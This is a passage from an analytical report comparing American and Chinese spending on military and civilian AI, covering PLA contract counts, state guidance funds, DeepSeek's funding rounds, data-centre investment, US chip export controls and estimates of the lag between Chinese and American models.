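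The Group's total is of little use for estimating AI spending because it covers everything from frigates to satellites. Unlike counting contracts, pricing finished systems can capture secret purchases and state firms' own spending once they result in something visible. Deal cites satellite images of a Chengdu aircraft plant that grew between 2019 and 2024, probably to mass-produce the J-20 stealth fighter. But such images do not show the software in the aircraft. The method also misses research that has not yet produced a weapon, and civilian models that the PLA uses free of charge. Applying CSET's 1.9 per cent to the $158 billion would give $3.0 billion, but this figure would be unreliable because it combines a share of Chinese contracts from 2020 with a 2024 total at American prices.

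### Newer figures for AI alone

There appears to be no newer estimate of the PLA's total AI spending. The closest is a partial count in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), which found 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 awards with a listed value were worth $535.5 million in total.

The $535.5 million works out to about $268 million a year, a sixth of CSET's $1.6 billion. This doesn't mean that spending fell, because CSET's figure is an extrapolation to the whole equipment budget, whereas the $535.5 million is a sum of published prices. It is better to compare priced contracts alone, which rose from $49 million over eight months in 2020 to about $183 million from May to December 2024, nearly four times as much. Even this comparison is loose, because the two teams gathered and sorted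 their notices differently. McFaul and colleagues used language models to help pick out AI contracts, and may simply have found more of them.

The paper's own data are a safer measure of growth. It counted 1,039 AI awards worth $163 million between May and December 2023, and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. The number of awards rose by a fifth and their value by an eighth. The PLA's published AI purchases were growing faster than its official budget, but far more slowly than the American request for fiscal 2027 would imply.

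The count has the same gaps as the 2020 one. It includes no classified documents, and McFaul and colleagues say it may not represent everything the PLA buys. Most of the contracts were small, with an average value of about $256,000, so one secret major weapons programme of typical size could cost more than all of them combined.

### American and Chinese figures side by side

The table gives the main figures for both countries. American years from 2026 on are fiscal years.

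| Year | Country | Figure | What it counts | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | China | At most $2.7 billion | Defence-related AI research | Low: a ceiling, and the true figure may be much smaller |
| 2020 | China | $1.6 billion | AI and autonomous equipment, scaled up from a share of contracts | Low: gives the rough scale at best |
| 2020 | US | $2.5–4.8 billion | AI, unmanned and autonomous systems in procurement and research budgets | Medium: real budgets, but analysts draw the line differently |
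| 2023–24 | China | $535.5 million over two years | Published AI contracts that gave a price | High as a count, low as a measure of spending |
| 2024 | China | $158 billion | All equipment, at American prices | Medium for hardware, none for AI |
| 2024 | US | $152 billion | All equipment | High for hardware, none for AI |
| 2025 | China | $336 billion | All military spending, SIPRI estimate | Medium: rests partly on estimates of hidden items |
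| 2025 | US | $954 billion | All military spending, SIPRI estimate | High |
| 2026 | China | $277 billion | Official defence budget | High as an announcement, but incomplete |
| 2026 | US | $13.4 billion | Request for autonomous and remotely operated systems | High as a request, mostly for vehicles |
| 2027 | US | $102.5 billion | Reconciliation request for drones, AI computing and related projects | High as a request, very unlikely to pass in full |

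The ratio of US to Chinese spending varies widely depending on which figures in this table are compared. The United States spent nearly three times as much as China on its military overall in 2025, but China spent 4 per cent more on equipment in 2024. The US fiscal 2026 request for autonomous systems is eight times CSET's $1.6 billion figure for China, and the fiscal 2027 request is nearly 400 times the value of a year of published PLA contracts.

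The last two comparisons are meaningless because they set American budget requests, which include whole drones and in one case data centres, against Chinese contracts or an estimate drawn from them. The first two compare roughly similar things, but neither is about AI. The 2020 figures come closest to a fair comparison of military AI, but they can't show whether the two countries spent about the same or the United States spent three times as much. A sound ratio would need both countries' actual payments for the same kinds of system in the same year, including secret programmes and research. China publishes none of this, and the Pentagon's accounts do not separate AI from the machines that carry it. Even a ratio based on those payments would leave out the cost of civilian models.

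Without a sound ratio, officials can choose the number that suits them. While pressing Congress for his $1.5 trillion defence budget, Trump wrote that China was spending "over 4 Trillion Dollars" on its military, including subsidies, according to the Hindustan Times. That is about 12 times SIPRI's estimate for 2025. Fravel and colleagues warned in 2024 that inflated figures could lead Washington to overreact, and could also lead China to take risks if its leaders believed them.

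## Private capital in the United States and state capital in China

Private investors pay for much of the civilian AI development that military budgets don't cover, especially in the United States. In 2025 they put $285.9 billion into American AI companies, 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into Chinese ones, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. One funding round for OpenAI raised $40 billion, more than three times the Chinese total.

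The figures come from the data company Quid and cover private financing, such as venture capital, for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. They don't include data centres that companies such as Google and Alibaba build with their own revenue. They also exclude Chinese government funds, so Stanford HAI warns that they probably understate China's spending.

The $12.4 billion probably includes some state money. State-linked investors supplied 20 per cent of the money in China's yuan-denominated venture funds in 2014 and 41 per cent in 2023, according to a financier interviewed in KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy*. A venture fund that looks private may therefore be investing a city government's money.

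### How a government guidance fund works

Much of the Chinese state's investment in AI goes through government guidance funds, which are meant to earn a return and to build up industries the government favours. *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021) describes how officials set up and run these funds.

A Chinese city that wants a robotics industry might create a fund with a target of 10 billion yuan and put in 2 or 3 billion from its own budget. It would then seek the other 70 to 80 per cent from outside investors. Many of these are state-owned companies and state banks, although officials call all the outside contributions "social capital", which suggests private money. To attract investors, the city may give up its own interest payments or agree to bear their losses.

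A manager, known as the general partner, chooses the investments. The manager may be a company that the government set up, a state investment firm or an outside professional. It can buy shares in a robotics company directly, but it usually puts the money into other funds, which choose the companies. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) found in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* that 73 per cent of government funds' investment went through such intermediaries.

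If the companies do well, the city shares in the profit. It can also ask for things that an ordinary investor would not. According to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, a common condition requires a company to put some of the money back into the local economy. The robotics company might have to open a factory in the city, even if another province would be cheaper.

Government funds can also draw in private investors later. Beraja and colleagues identified 4,115 AI firms with both government and private venture money, and the government invested first in 71 per cent of cases. Private investors were much more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the company directly than when government money had reached it through an intermediary. They seem to have valued the government's selection of the company more than the money, perhaps because a company with official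 backing is less likely to run into trouble with regulators.

The funds' results are harder to judge. Government-backed companies increased their software output by about 500 per cent by the end of 2023, faster than privately backed ones, but they started from a much lower level and still produced less in total. The number of software products is also a poor measure of their value. SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a Stanford brief on the study, calls it unclear whether the innovation justified the cost.

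### Why $184 billion cannot be added to $12.4 billion

Stanford HAI reports that guidance funds deployed an estimated $912 billion across all industries between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion in AI companies. These figures come from Beraja and colleagues, who describe the $912 billion both as the funds' total capital by mid-2023 and as the amount invested over the preceding decade. AI's share of investment in the study is 23 per cent. If that share is $184 billion, the funds invested about $800 billion in total, so the $912 billion is probably closer to their capital.

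The $184 billion covers up to 24 years of Chinese state investment, while the figure for American private investment covers a single year. Adding the full amount to China's $12.4 billion would therefore understate the American lead, cutting it from 23 times to about one and a half. Spread evenly, the $184 billion comes to less than $8 billion a year. Most of it probably came after 2015, when the funds' AI investment began to grow steadily. If all of it had, the average would be about $20 billion a year, and adding that to the Chinese figure would leave the American total about nine times as large.

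Even nine times is only a rough estimate, because any state money that reached companies through private venture funds may be counted in both Chinese figures. Beraja and colleagues also identified AI companies by searching business registrations for terms as broad as "automation" and "big data", so some of the $184 billion went to companies that Quid might not count as AI.

Targets for guidance funds are even less reliable. In early 2020 the funds had a combined target of 11 trillion yuan but had raised only 4.76 trillion, and Luong and colleagues found that much of the money raised never reached a project. According to Wang, investors had committed 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) to the funds by the end of 2024, but these commitments are promises to pay when a fund requests the money.

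### The national AI fund and DeepSeek

State money became more important to Chinese start-ups as foreign money left. Wang reports that deals involving foreign investors fell from 54.8 per cent of the total value of Chinese venture deals in 2018 to about 20 per cent in 2023. American restrictions on investing in Chinese technology drove some of these investors out, and Beijing's 2021 crackdown on internet companies made the sector less attractive.

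In January 2025 China set up the 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) National AI Industry Investment Fund to invest mainly in young companies. The United States had tightened its chip controls only days earlier, and Wang treats the fund as a response to American pressure. China could hardly have arranged a fund of this size in a few days, so earlier rounds of controls are a more likely cause.

Within a year Beijing added a national venture capital fund of 100 billion yuan ($14 billion), which officials hope will draw in a trillion yuan over its lifetime. Stanford HAI's timeline for 2025 lists a $138 billion state venture fund, but that figure is almost certainly the trillion yuan officials hope to attract, not the fund's own capital.

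The national AI fund's best-known investment is in DeepSeek, which had long relied on money from its founder's hedge fund. In June 2026 DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) from outside investors and the founder, Liang Wenfeng, who reportedly put in about 20 billion yuan. Only the national AI fund could invest directly, keep its votes and avoid a five-year lock-up, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*, which relays a Reuters report. The other outside investors had to accept the lock-up and invest without votes through a partnership that Liang manages.

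DeepSeek never announced the round, and Reuters could not verify the terms. A stock-exchange filing by a luggage maker with a small indirect stake supports the reported price. It implies that DeepSeek was worth 350.88 billion yuan (about $52 billion), according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*, whose headline gives the figure in Singapore dollars. The size of the state fund's investment is not public, so the fund's influence is hard to judge. But Liang told investors that he would put basic research and AGI ahead of short-term profit, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026). The state fund invested anyway, which fits Jamestown's view that Beijing wants AGI as well as adoption.

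DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion in a second funding round in October, and the investors included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Its two rounds together totaled almost twice Stanford HAI's figure for all private AI investment in China in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still raised far more, about $172 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone, according to Lee (2026), in *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*.

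### The drafted data-centre plan

By mid-2026 Chinese agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of data centres, according to Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*. State telecoms companies such as China Mobile would run most of the centres, and domestic suppliers would provide at least 80 per cent of the technology, including AI chips. The money would come mainly from government bonds and state investment funds. Bloomberg's sources, unnamed people familiar with the talks, said that discussions were at an early stage and the details could change.

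The Chinese government has adopted the network, but apparently not this plan for funding it. A high-level decision in April 2026 made computing one of six national infrastructure networks, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). The September article mentions neither the 2 trillion yuan nor the 80 per cent rule.

The official figure is larger, but it forecasts spending by all investors, including private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent, which Bloomberg's figure of 2 trillion yuan excludes. On 31 July, a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission said that computing networks would receive 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) in new direct investment between 2026 and 2030, most of it from companies, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). Bloomberg's figure could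 be the state's part of the 4 trillion, but no official has confirmed that.

### Yearly spending compared

Bloomberg compared China's $295 billion with the $725 billion that leading American companies planned to spend in 2026. But the Chinese figure covers five years, so it averages $59 billion a year, about a twelfth of the American figure. The American figure had barely changed by October, when Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend a combined $720 billion to $740 billion for the year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They spent more than $210 billion of that in the third quarter.

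The table shows the main figures in billions of dollars per year. Lee reports the estimates by the investment manager Capital Group and the bank Goldman Sachs.

| What it counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by major technology companies, 2025 (Capital Group) | 425 | 57 |
| The same, 2026 | 791 | 118 |
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, 2026 plans | 720–740 | – |
| AI investment by leading internet companies, 2026 (Goldman Sachs) | – | over 70 |
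| Private investment in AI companies, 2025 | 286 | 12 |
| Drafted state data-centre plan, a fifth of the total | – | 59 |
| Official forecast for computing networks, a fifth of the total | – | 118 |
| Guidance-fund investment in AI companies, average for 2000–2023 | – | 8 |

The rows overlap, so they do not add up to a total for either country. Investors fund OpenAI, for example, which pays cloud companies for computing and so helps fund their data centres. The official Chinese forecast includes company spending, so the two figures of $118 billion probably cover much of the same investment.

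Capital Group's comparison is the fairest because it applies the same measure to both countries. By that measure, American companies will spend 6.7 times as much as Chinese ones in 2026, down from 7.5 times in 2025. If Beijing adopted the drafted plan in full and it added $59 billion to company spending in a typical year, the ratio would fall, but only to about 4.5.

The Chinese estimate for 2026 may be high. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent only 64.7 billion yuan, about $9.5 billion, in the first quarter. Reaching $118 billion would require a steep rise later in the year or heavy spending by others, such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The American figures also include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. A dollar generally buys more in China, where Bloomberg found that data centres cost less to build, but export controls limit which chips companies there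 can buy.

### What could go wrong in the United States

The American companies Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Oracle together spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Only Microsoft covered its spending from its operations. The largest technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after the third-quarter results, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times.

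Borrowing fills part of the gap. The same five companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Bank of America estimates that capital spending by the large cloud companies could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027, which would leave them about $163 billion short.

Whether this is a bubble depends on future demand, much of which is supposed to come from a few AI developers that themselves rely on investors. OpenAI has agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over five years from 2027, an average of $60 billion a year. Stanford HAI puts OpenAI's annualised revenue around the start of 2026 at about $25 billion. That revenue may well grow fast enough to pay Oracle. If it didn't and investors stopped funding OpenAI, Oracle would have built data centres for a customer that could not afford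 them.

Eight technology companies make up more than 40 per cent of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American shares, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). A crash would therefore also hit pension savings and could contribute to a recession.

The evidence on future AI spending is mixed. PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at large American companies between May and July, and none planned to cut their AI budget. In a Bank of America survey in November, 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one big cloud company to announce a spending cut within six months. The executives know their own budgets better than fund managers do, but steady budgets would not pay for data centres built in expectation of rapid growth.

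A crash would leave the existing data centres standing, and new owners could buy them cheaply. But it would reduce the next round of construction, and the US government cannot easily order companies to build.

### Duplication, idle data centres and debt in China

Chinese state funds are meant to invest for the long term, and national guidance funds often have a life of 15 to 20 years, but the people who spend the money have less time. Local officials change posts every three to five years and want results before they move. Private fund managers protect themselves with clauses that make a company buy back their shares, with interest, if it misses a target such as a stock-market listing. Wang found such clauses in more than 80 per cent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals, and about two-thirds of the clauses make the founder personally liable.

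Officials and investors also tend to back the same sectors at once, because a signal from Beijing makes a sector look safe. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, many of them nearly identical. Local governments and companies proposed more than 500 data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024, many of them outside the western provinces where power is cheap and Beijing wanted them built. Many of the resulting centres have stood idle or run at 20 to 30 per cent of capacity, and developers have scrapped more than 100 projects. Chips and buildings cost much the same whether or not anyone uses them, so each hour of useful computing costs up to four times as much at a centre running at 25 per cent of capacity as at a full one.

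Wang argues that this waste is part of how Chinese industrial policy works. About 500 electric-car ventures appeared in China between 2015 and 2019, and roughly 400 later closed, but the survivors learned to build cars cheaply and BYD overtook Tesla in sales of battery-electric cars. Competition among Chinese AI developers has similarly cut the price of using their models by more than 90 per cent. The comparison works better for models than for data centres, because an AI chip that sits idle for three years loses much of its value as newer chips do the same work at lower cost.

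A July 2026 commentary in Caixin Global accepts the waste for a different reason, arguing that the United States risks investing too much and China too little, and that some redundant projects are worth accepting to keep up. This is a reasonable case for building more computing capacity, but not for building it where nobody will use it.

Debt limits how long local governments can keep investing. They pay for guidance funds partly with revenue from land sales, which China's long property slump has reduced. A city that promised to bear other investors' losses could face a large bill just as its revenue falls. The draft national plan would move more of the borrowing to the central government, partly through bonds that usually run for more than ten years. Such long terms suit buildings and power lines, but Beijing would have to replace the chips long before it finished repaying the bonds.

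### State stakes in America and private giants in China

The American government is also becoming an investor. In August 2025 it bought a 9.9 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, and in May 2026 it committed $2 billion for stakes in nine quantum-computing companies, according to Enki AI's *US Government AI Investment, $8.9 B Intel Deal and Quantum Stakes*. The Intel stake cost slightly more than China's entire national AI fund. Chen (2026) argues in *The Big AI State* that the Trump administration is running huge government technology projects while also deregulating the industry.

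These deals are still small beside private spending. Federal contracts and grants for AI came to about $20.4 billion between 2013 and 2024, according to the policy chapter of Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). That is about $1.7 billion a year, less than the four largest companies now spend in a day. The Pentagon's $46 billion request for its own data centres would greatly increase federal spending, but it depends on the stalled reconciliation bill.

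Private companies pay for more of China's build-out than the phrase "state capital" suggests. Capital Group's figure of $118 billion for technology companies in 2026 is twice a year's share of the drafted state plan. In Inner Mongolia, private computing companies had invested more than 200 billion yuan (about $29 billion) by mid-2026, according to Xinhua. Some private companies also face the same financial strain as their American rivals. According to Lee, Alibaba's capital spending rose by 75 per cent in the second quarter while its profit fell by 75 per cent, and it then sold about $10.2 billion of new shares to pay for more AI.

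The two countries differ more clearly in the control that comes with public money. China's national AI fund kept its voting rights in DeepSeek when private investors had to give up theirs. The US government has no comparable stake in a leading AI developer, though some politicians want one. Trump has reportedly discussed government stakes with AI companies, but by July 2026 the White House had released no details. A Senate bill would require certain AI companies to give half their equity to a public fund, along with voting rights and board seats. The Congressional Research Service says companies or their shareholders might challenge such a law as unconstitutional.

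## Chips, export controls and the gap between the countries' models

Chinese technology companies have plenty of money for AI, but they cannot legally import Nvidia's best chips. The United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. American developers now have several times as much compute as Chinese ones, yet the best Chinese models trail the best publicly available American ones by only a few months.

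### From chipmaking machines to trained models

An AI chip passes through several companies, usually in several countries. A lithography machine uses light to print circuits on silicon wafers. A foundry uses these machines to make logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. A packaging plant joins the dies to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that feed them data quickly. Data-centre owners link thousands of finished chips, and developers train models on them.

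| Link | Main suppliers to American developers | Main suppliers to Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | Older ASML machines |
| Foundry | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC |
| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | CXMT and XMC, plus stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory |
| Chip design | Nvidia | Huawei, and Nvidia where they can get it |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, state telecoms companies, rented sites abroad |
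| Models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba |

Foreign companies dominate the first three links even in the American supply chain. The US government therefore relies on allied governments and on its foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to goods made abroad with American technology. Under this rule, TSMC sometimes needs an American licence to sell Taiwanese-made chips to China.

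Huawei's main problems are in those same three links. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than 5-nanometre-class chips this decade, because it cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. TSMC already fits about twice as many transistors into the same area. For now, the shortage of HBM limits Huawei even more.

### What Washington restricts, and how licences work

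The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the US export controls. It says its October 2022 and October 2023 rules restrict China's ability to buy and make advanced chips. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the controls. Companies must apply for a licence to export restricted items. Under a "presumption of denial", officials nearly always refuse, while under "case-by-case review" they judge each sale against published conditions.

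Since January 2025, foundries have also had to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted data-centre chip. TSMC reportedly made many of the logic dies in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, and the rule makes such orders harder to disguise.

American policy on chip exports has shifted repeatedly. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, and four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. According to *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025), the Trump administration also halted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the American limits, in April 2025, then allowed them again three months later.

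The Bureau loosened the controls most in January 2026, when it moved Nvidia's much stronger H200 to case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, or reduce the production capacity available to those customers. Chinese buyers had to follow compliance procedures. An outside laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, so they entered the United States on their way to China and the government charged a 25 per cent tariff. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of the Bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

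Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why. By then Beijing had restricted imports. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without Chinese approval, and several large internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Chinese orders were weak mainly because the government held them back, even though the companies were short of compute.

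### The new limits on renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia chips in other countries, especially Malaysia. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October that these rentals supplied 24 per cent of China's AI compute, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. The historian Chris Miller, in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, puts the share at a fifth and says it could reach a third in 2027 as new data centres open.

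A rule that took effect on 19 November closes most of this route. Suppliers of restricted chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. That is about 750 Nvidia H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

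Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner later rents them to Chinese customers. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. If a data centre withholds information about its customers, the Bureau presumes that its suppliers know of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, unless the recipient is American-owned. Nvidia told customers in the four Asian countries that it would not deliver advanced chips, though it was unclear for how long, according to Infostart's *Jensen Huang bőrdzsekije újra fénylik, de az Nvidia mozgástere egyre szűkül* (2026), citing the Financial Times.

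The rule has at least two weak points. Its limit applies to a single data centre or a linked group, so a Chinese company might rent just under 750 H100s at each of many unconnected sites. This would work poorly for training a large model, because the chips must exchange data constantly, but it could work for answering users' questions. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media use, and the chips that run those systems can also run a language model. Enforcement will depend on data centres knowing what their customers do.

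Smuggling is the other route. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. Trade records support part of this estimate. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Mint warns that the new rule could increase smuggling, as Malaysian data centres lose their Chinese customers and look for buyers.

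### China's counter-measures

Huawei is China's main alternative to Nvidia. Analysts compare the two companies' chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of an Nvidia H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains the method. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so the totals are about 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's total is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and its real performance is probably lower still because its software is less mature.

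Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 chips, while a comparable Nvidia system connects 72. Each Huawei chip has a third of the performance of an Nvidia chip, but having five times as many more than offsets this, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. This helps a developer who needs one powerful system, but it doesn't increase the number of chips China can make.

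Beijing also keeps foreign chips out to guarantee a market for Huawei and its domestic rivals, which leaves China with much less computing power. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the 600,000 H200s held in Hong Kong have about two-thirds as much computing power as all the chips Huawei will produce in 2026.

China's strongest means of retaliation is its control over mineral supplies. In December 2024, after Washington tightened its chip controls, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and military equipment. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Beijing added controls on seven rare earths in April 2025 and widened them that October. This pressure worked at least once. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei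 Ascend Production Ramp* cites Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that Washington had to let Nvidia resume sales to restart Chinese shipments of vital materials.

Beijing suspended many of these measures in the trade truce of late 2025. It threatened retaliation over the November 2026 rental rule, but a week later extended its pause on the minerals ban to 27 January 2027. It may be holding retaliation in reserve because using it would end a truce that also protects Chinese exporters from tariffs.

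### Measuring the hardware gap

In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *Huawei Horinger* puts the Chinese site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, which implies well over a million at Colossus 2. The researchers watched the site by satellite and estimated its power use from the cooling equipment. They combined that estimate with company statements and data on Huawei's chips, so the capacity figure depends partly on which chips they think are inside.

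Horinger is about two years behind by this measure, because a Google site held the record in August 2024 with about 80,000 H100-equivalents. The record has since doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. If that pace continues, Horinger will have about 3 per cent of the leader's capacity in early 2028, even after a planned expansion to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

Comparing single sites exaggerates the national gap, because China could spread its chips over more sites. Epoch AI found that 72 per cent of all AI compute installed since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, a ratio of about seven to one.

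### Measuring the model gap

Analysts usually express the model gap in months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* measures the time between an open-weight model's release and that of the first closed model to reach its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general score of model ability. The lag was nearly ten months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, and has since shrunk to between 2 and 3.5 months for the leading open-weight models. It was 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in 2026.

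A lag of a few months can still mean a noticeable difference in ability. From January to May 2026, Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months on its own index, and found that this equalled the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers may tune their models to public tests, or the answers may leak into the training data. The 3.4-month figure for GLM-5.2 could therefore understate its lag on unfamiliar work.

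The gap is wider for cyber operations. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged by four to seven months on the institute's own hacking tests. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI found that, despite the lag, the open-weight GLM 5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes.

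All these figures compare open-weight models with closed ones. They are used as a proxy for the gap between China and the United States because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. But they leave out any stronger models that Chinese companies keep closed or that American laboratories have not released.

### How a large hardware gap can produce a small model gap

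Chinese developers use more American hardware than Huawei's output suggests. If smuggled chips supply about a third of the compute inside China, and rentals abroad supply a quarter of all the compute Chinese companies use, these two routes provide roughly half of the total. ByteDance and Alibaba have reportedly trained models overseas. The gap between American and Chinese models is small partly because export controls are incomplete, and the November rule will be a test of how much those incomplete controls matter.

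Training one leading model takes only some of a country's chips. Much of the rest serves customers, where the United States has a clear lead. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. A shortage of compute can limit how many users a company serves without lowering its best model's test scores by much.

Scarcity has also pushed Chinese developers to use chips efficiently. Many of their models are divided into parts called experts and use only a few of them for each piece of text, which saves most of the calculation. Developers also process many users' requests together and run different stages of the work on different chips. They publish many of these methods along with their models, so each laboratory can build on the others' work. American companies can read the same papers, though, so efficiency narrows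 the gap only while Chinese developers are better at it or need it more.

Following the leading developers takes fewer resources than leading. A developer can put millions of questions to a stronger model and train its own on the answers, a method called distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese companies of doing this without permission. Distillation could explain how a laboratory with far less compute stays only a few months behind, but it would not by itself put that laboratory ahead.

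Unreleased American models make the true gap larger than the public one. Laboratories often use a new model internally for months before selling it. If the best internal American model were three months ahead of the best public one, a public gap of three months would mean a true gap of six.

### Do the controls preserve a lead or speed up China's independence?

Miller argues that privileged access to chips is an important reason American companies lead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more AI compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Epoch AI's figures support this, since that many chips would equal more than three years of Huawei's current output.

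Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, takes the opposite view. In April he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He argues that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, while a ban hands their business to Huawei. Epoch AI describes how a ban could help Huawei in this way. Developers who had to use Huawei chips would find the faults in its software, Huawei would fix them, and the chips would become attractive even to customers who have a choice.

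Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. But DeepSeek could not finish a training run for its R2 model on Huawei chips, even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia.

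The H200 episode counts against Huang's argument. Washington allowed the sale of a strong chip to China and Chinese companies wanted it, but Beijing refused most of the shipments. Allowing sales did not keep China dependent on American chips, because its government no longer accepts that dependence. Earlier controls may have caused Beijing to distrust American supply, and Washington is unlikely to have reduced that distrust by halting and restoring H20 sales within a few months. But Beijing was already excluding foreign technology companies in the 2010s to help domestic ones, well before the chip controls.

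China wants chip independence but is short of the memory and lithography machines it needs. About a third of the chips Huawei will make in 2026 depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay near 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei's output would reach 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia may produce in 2028.

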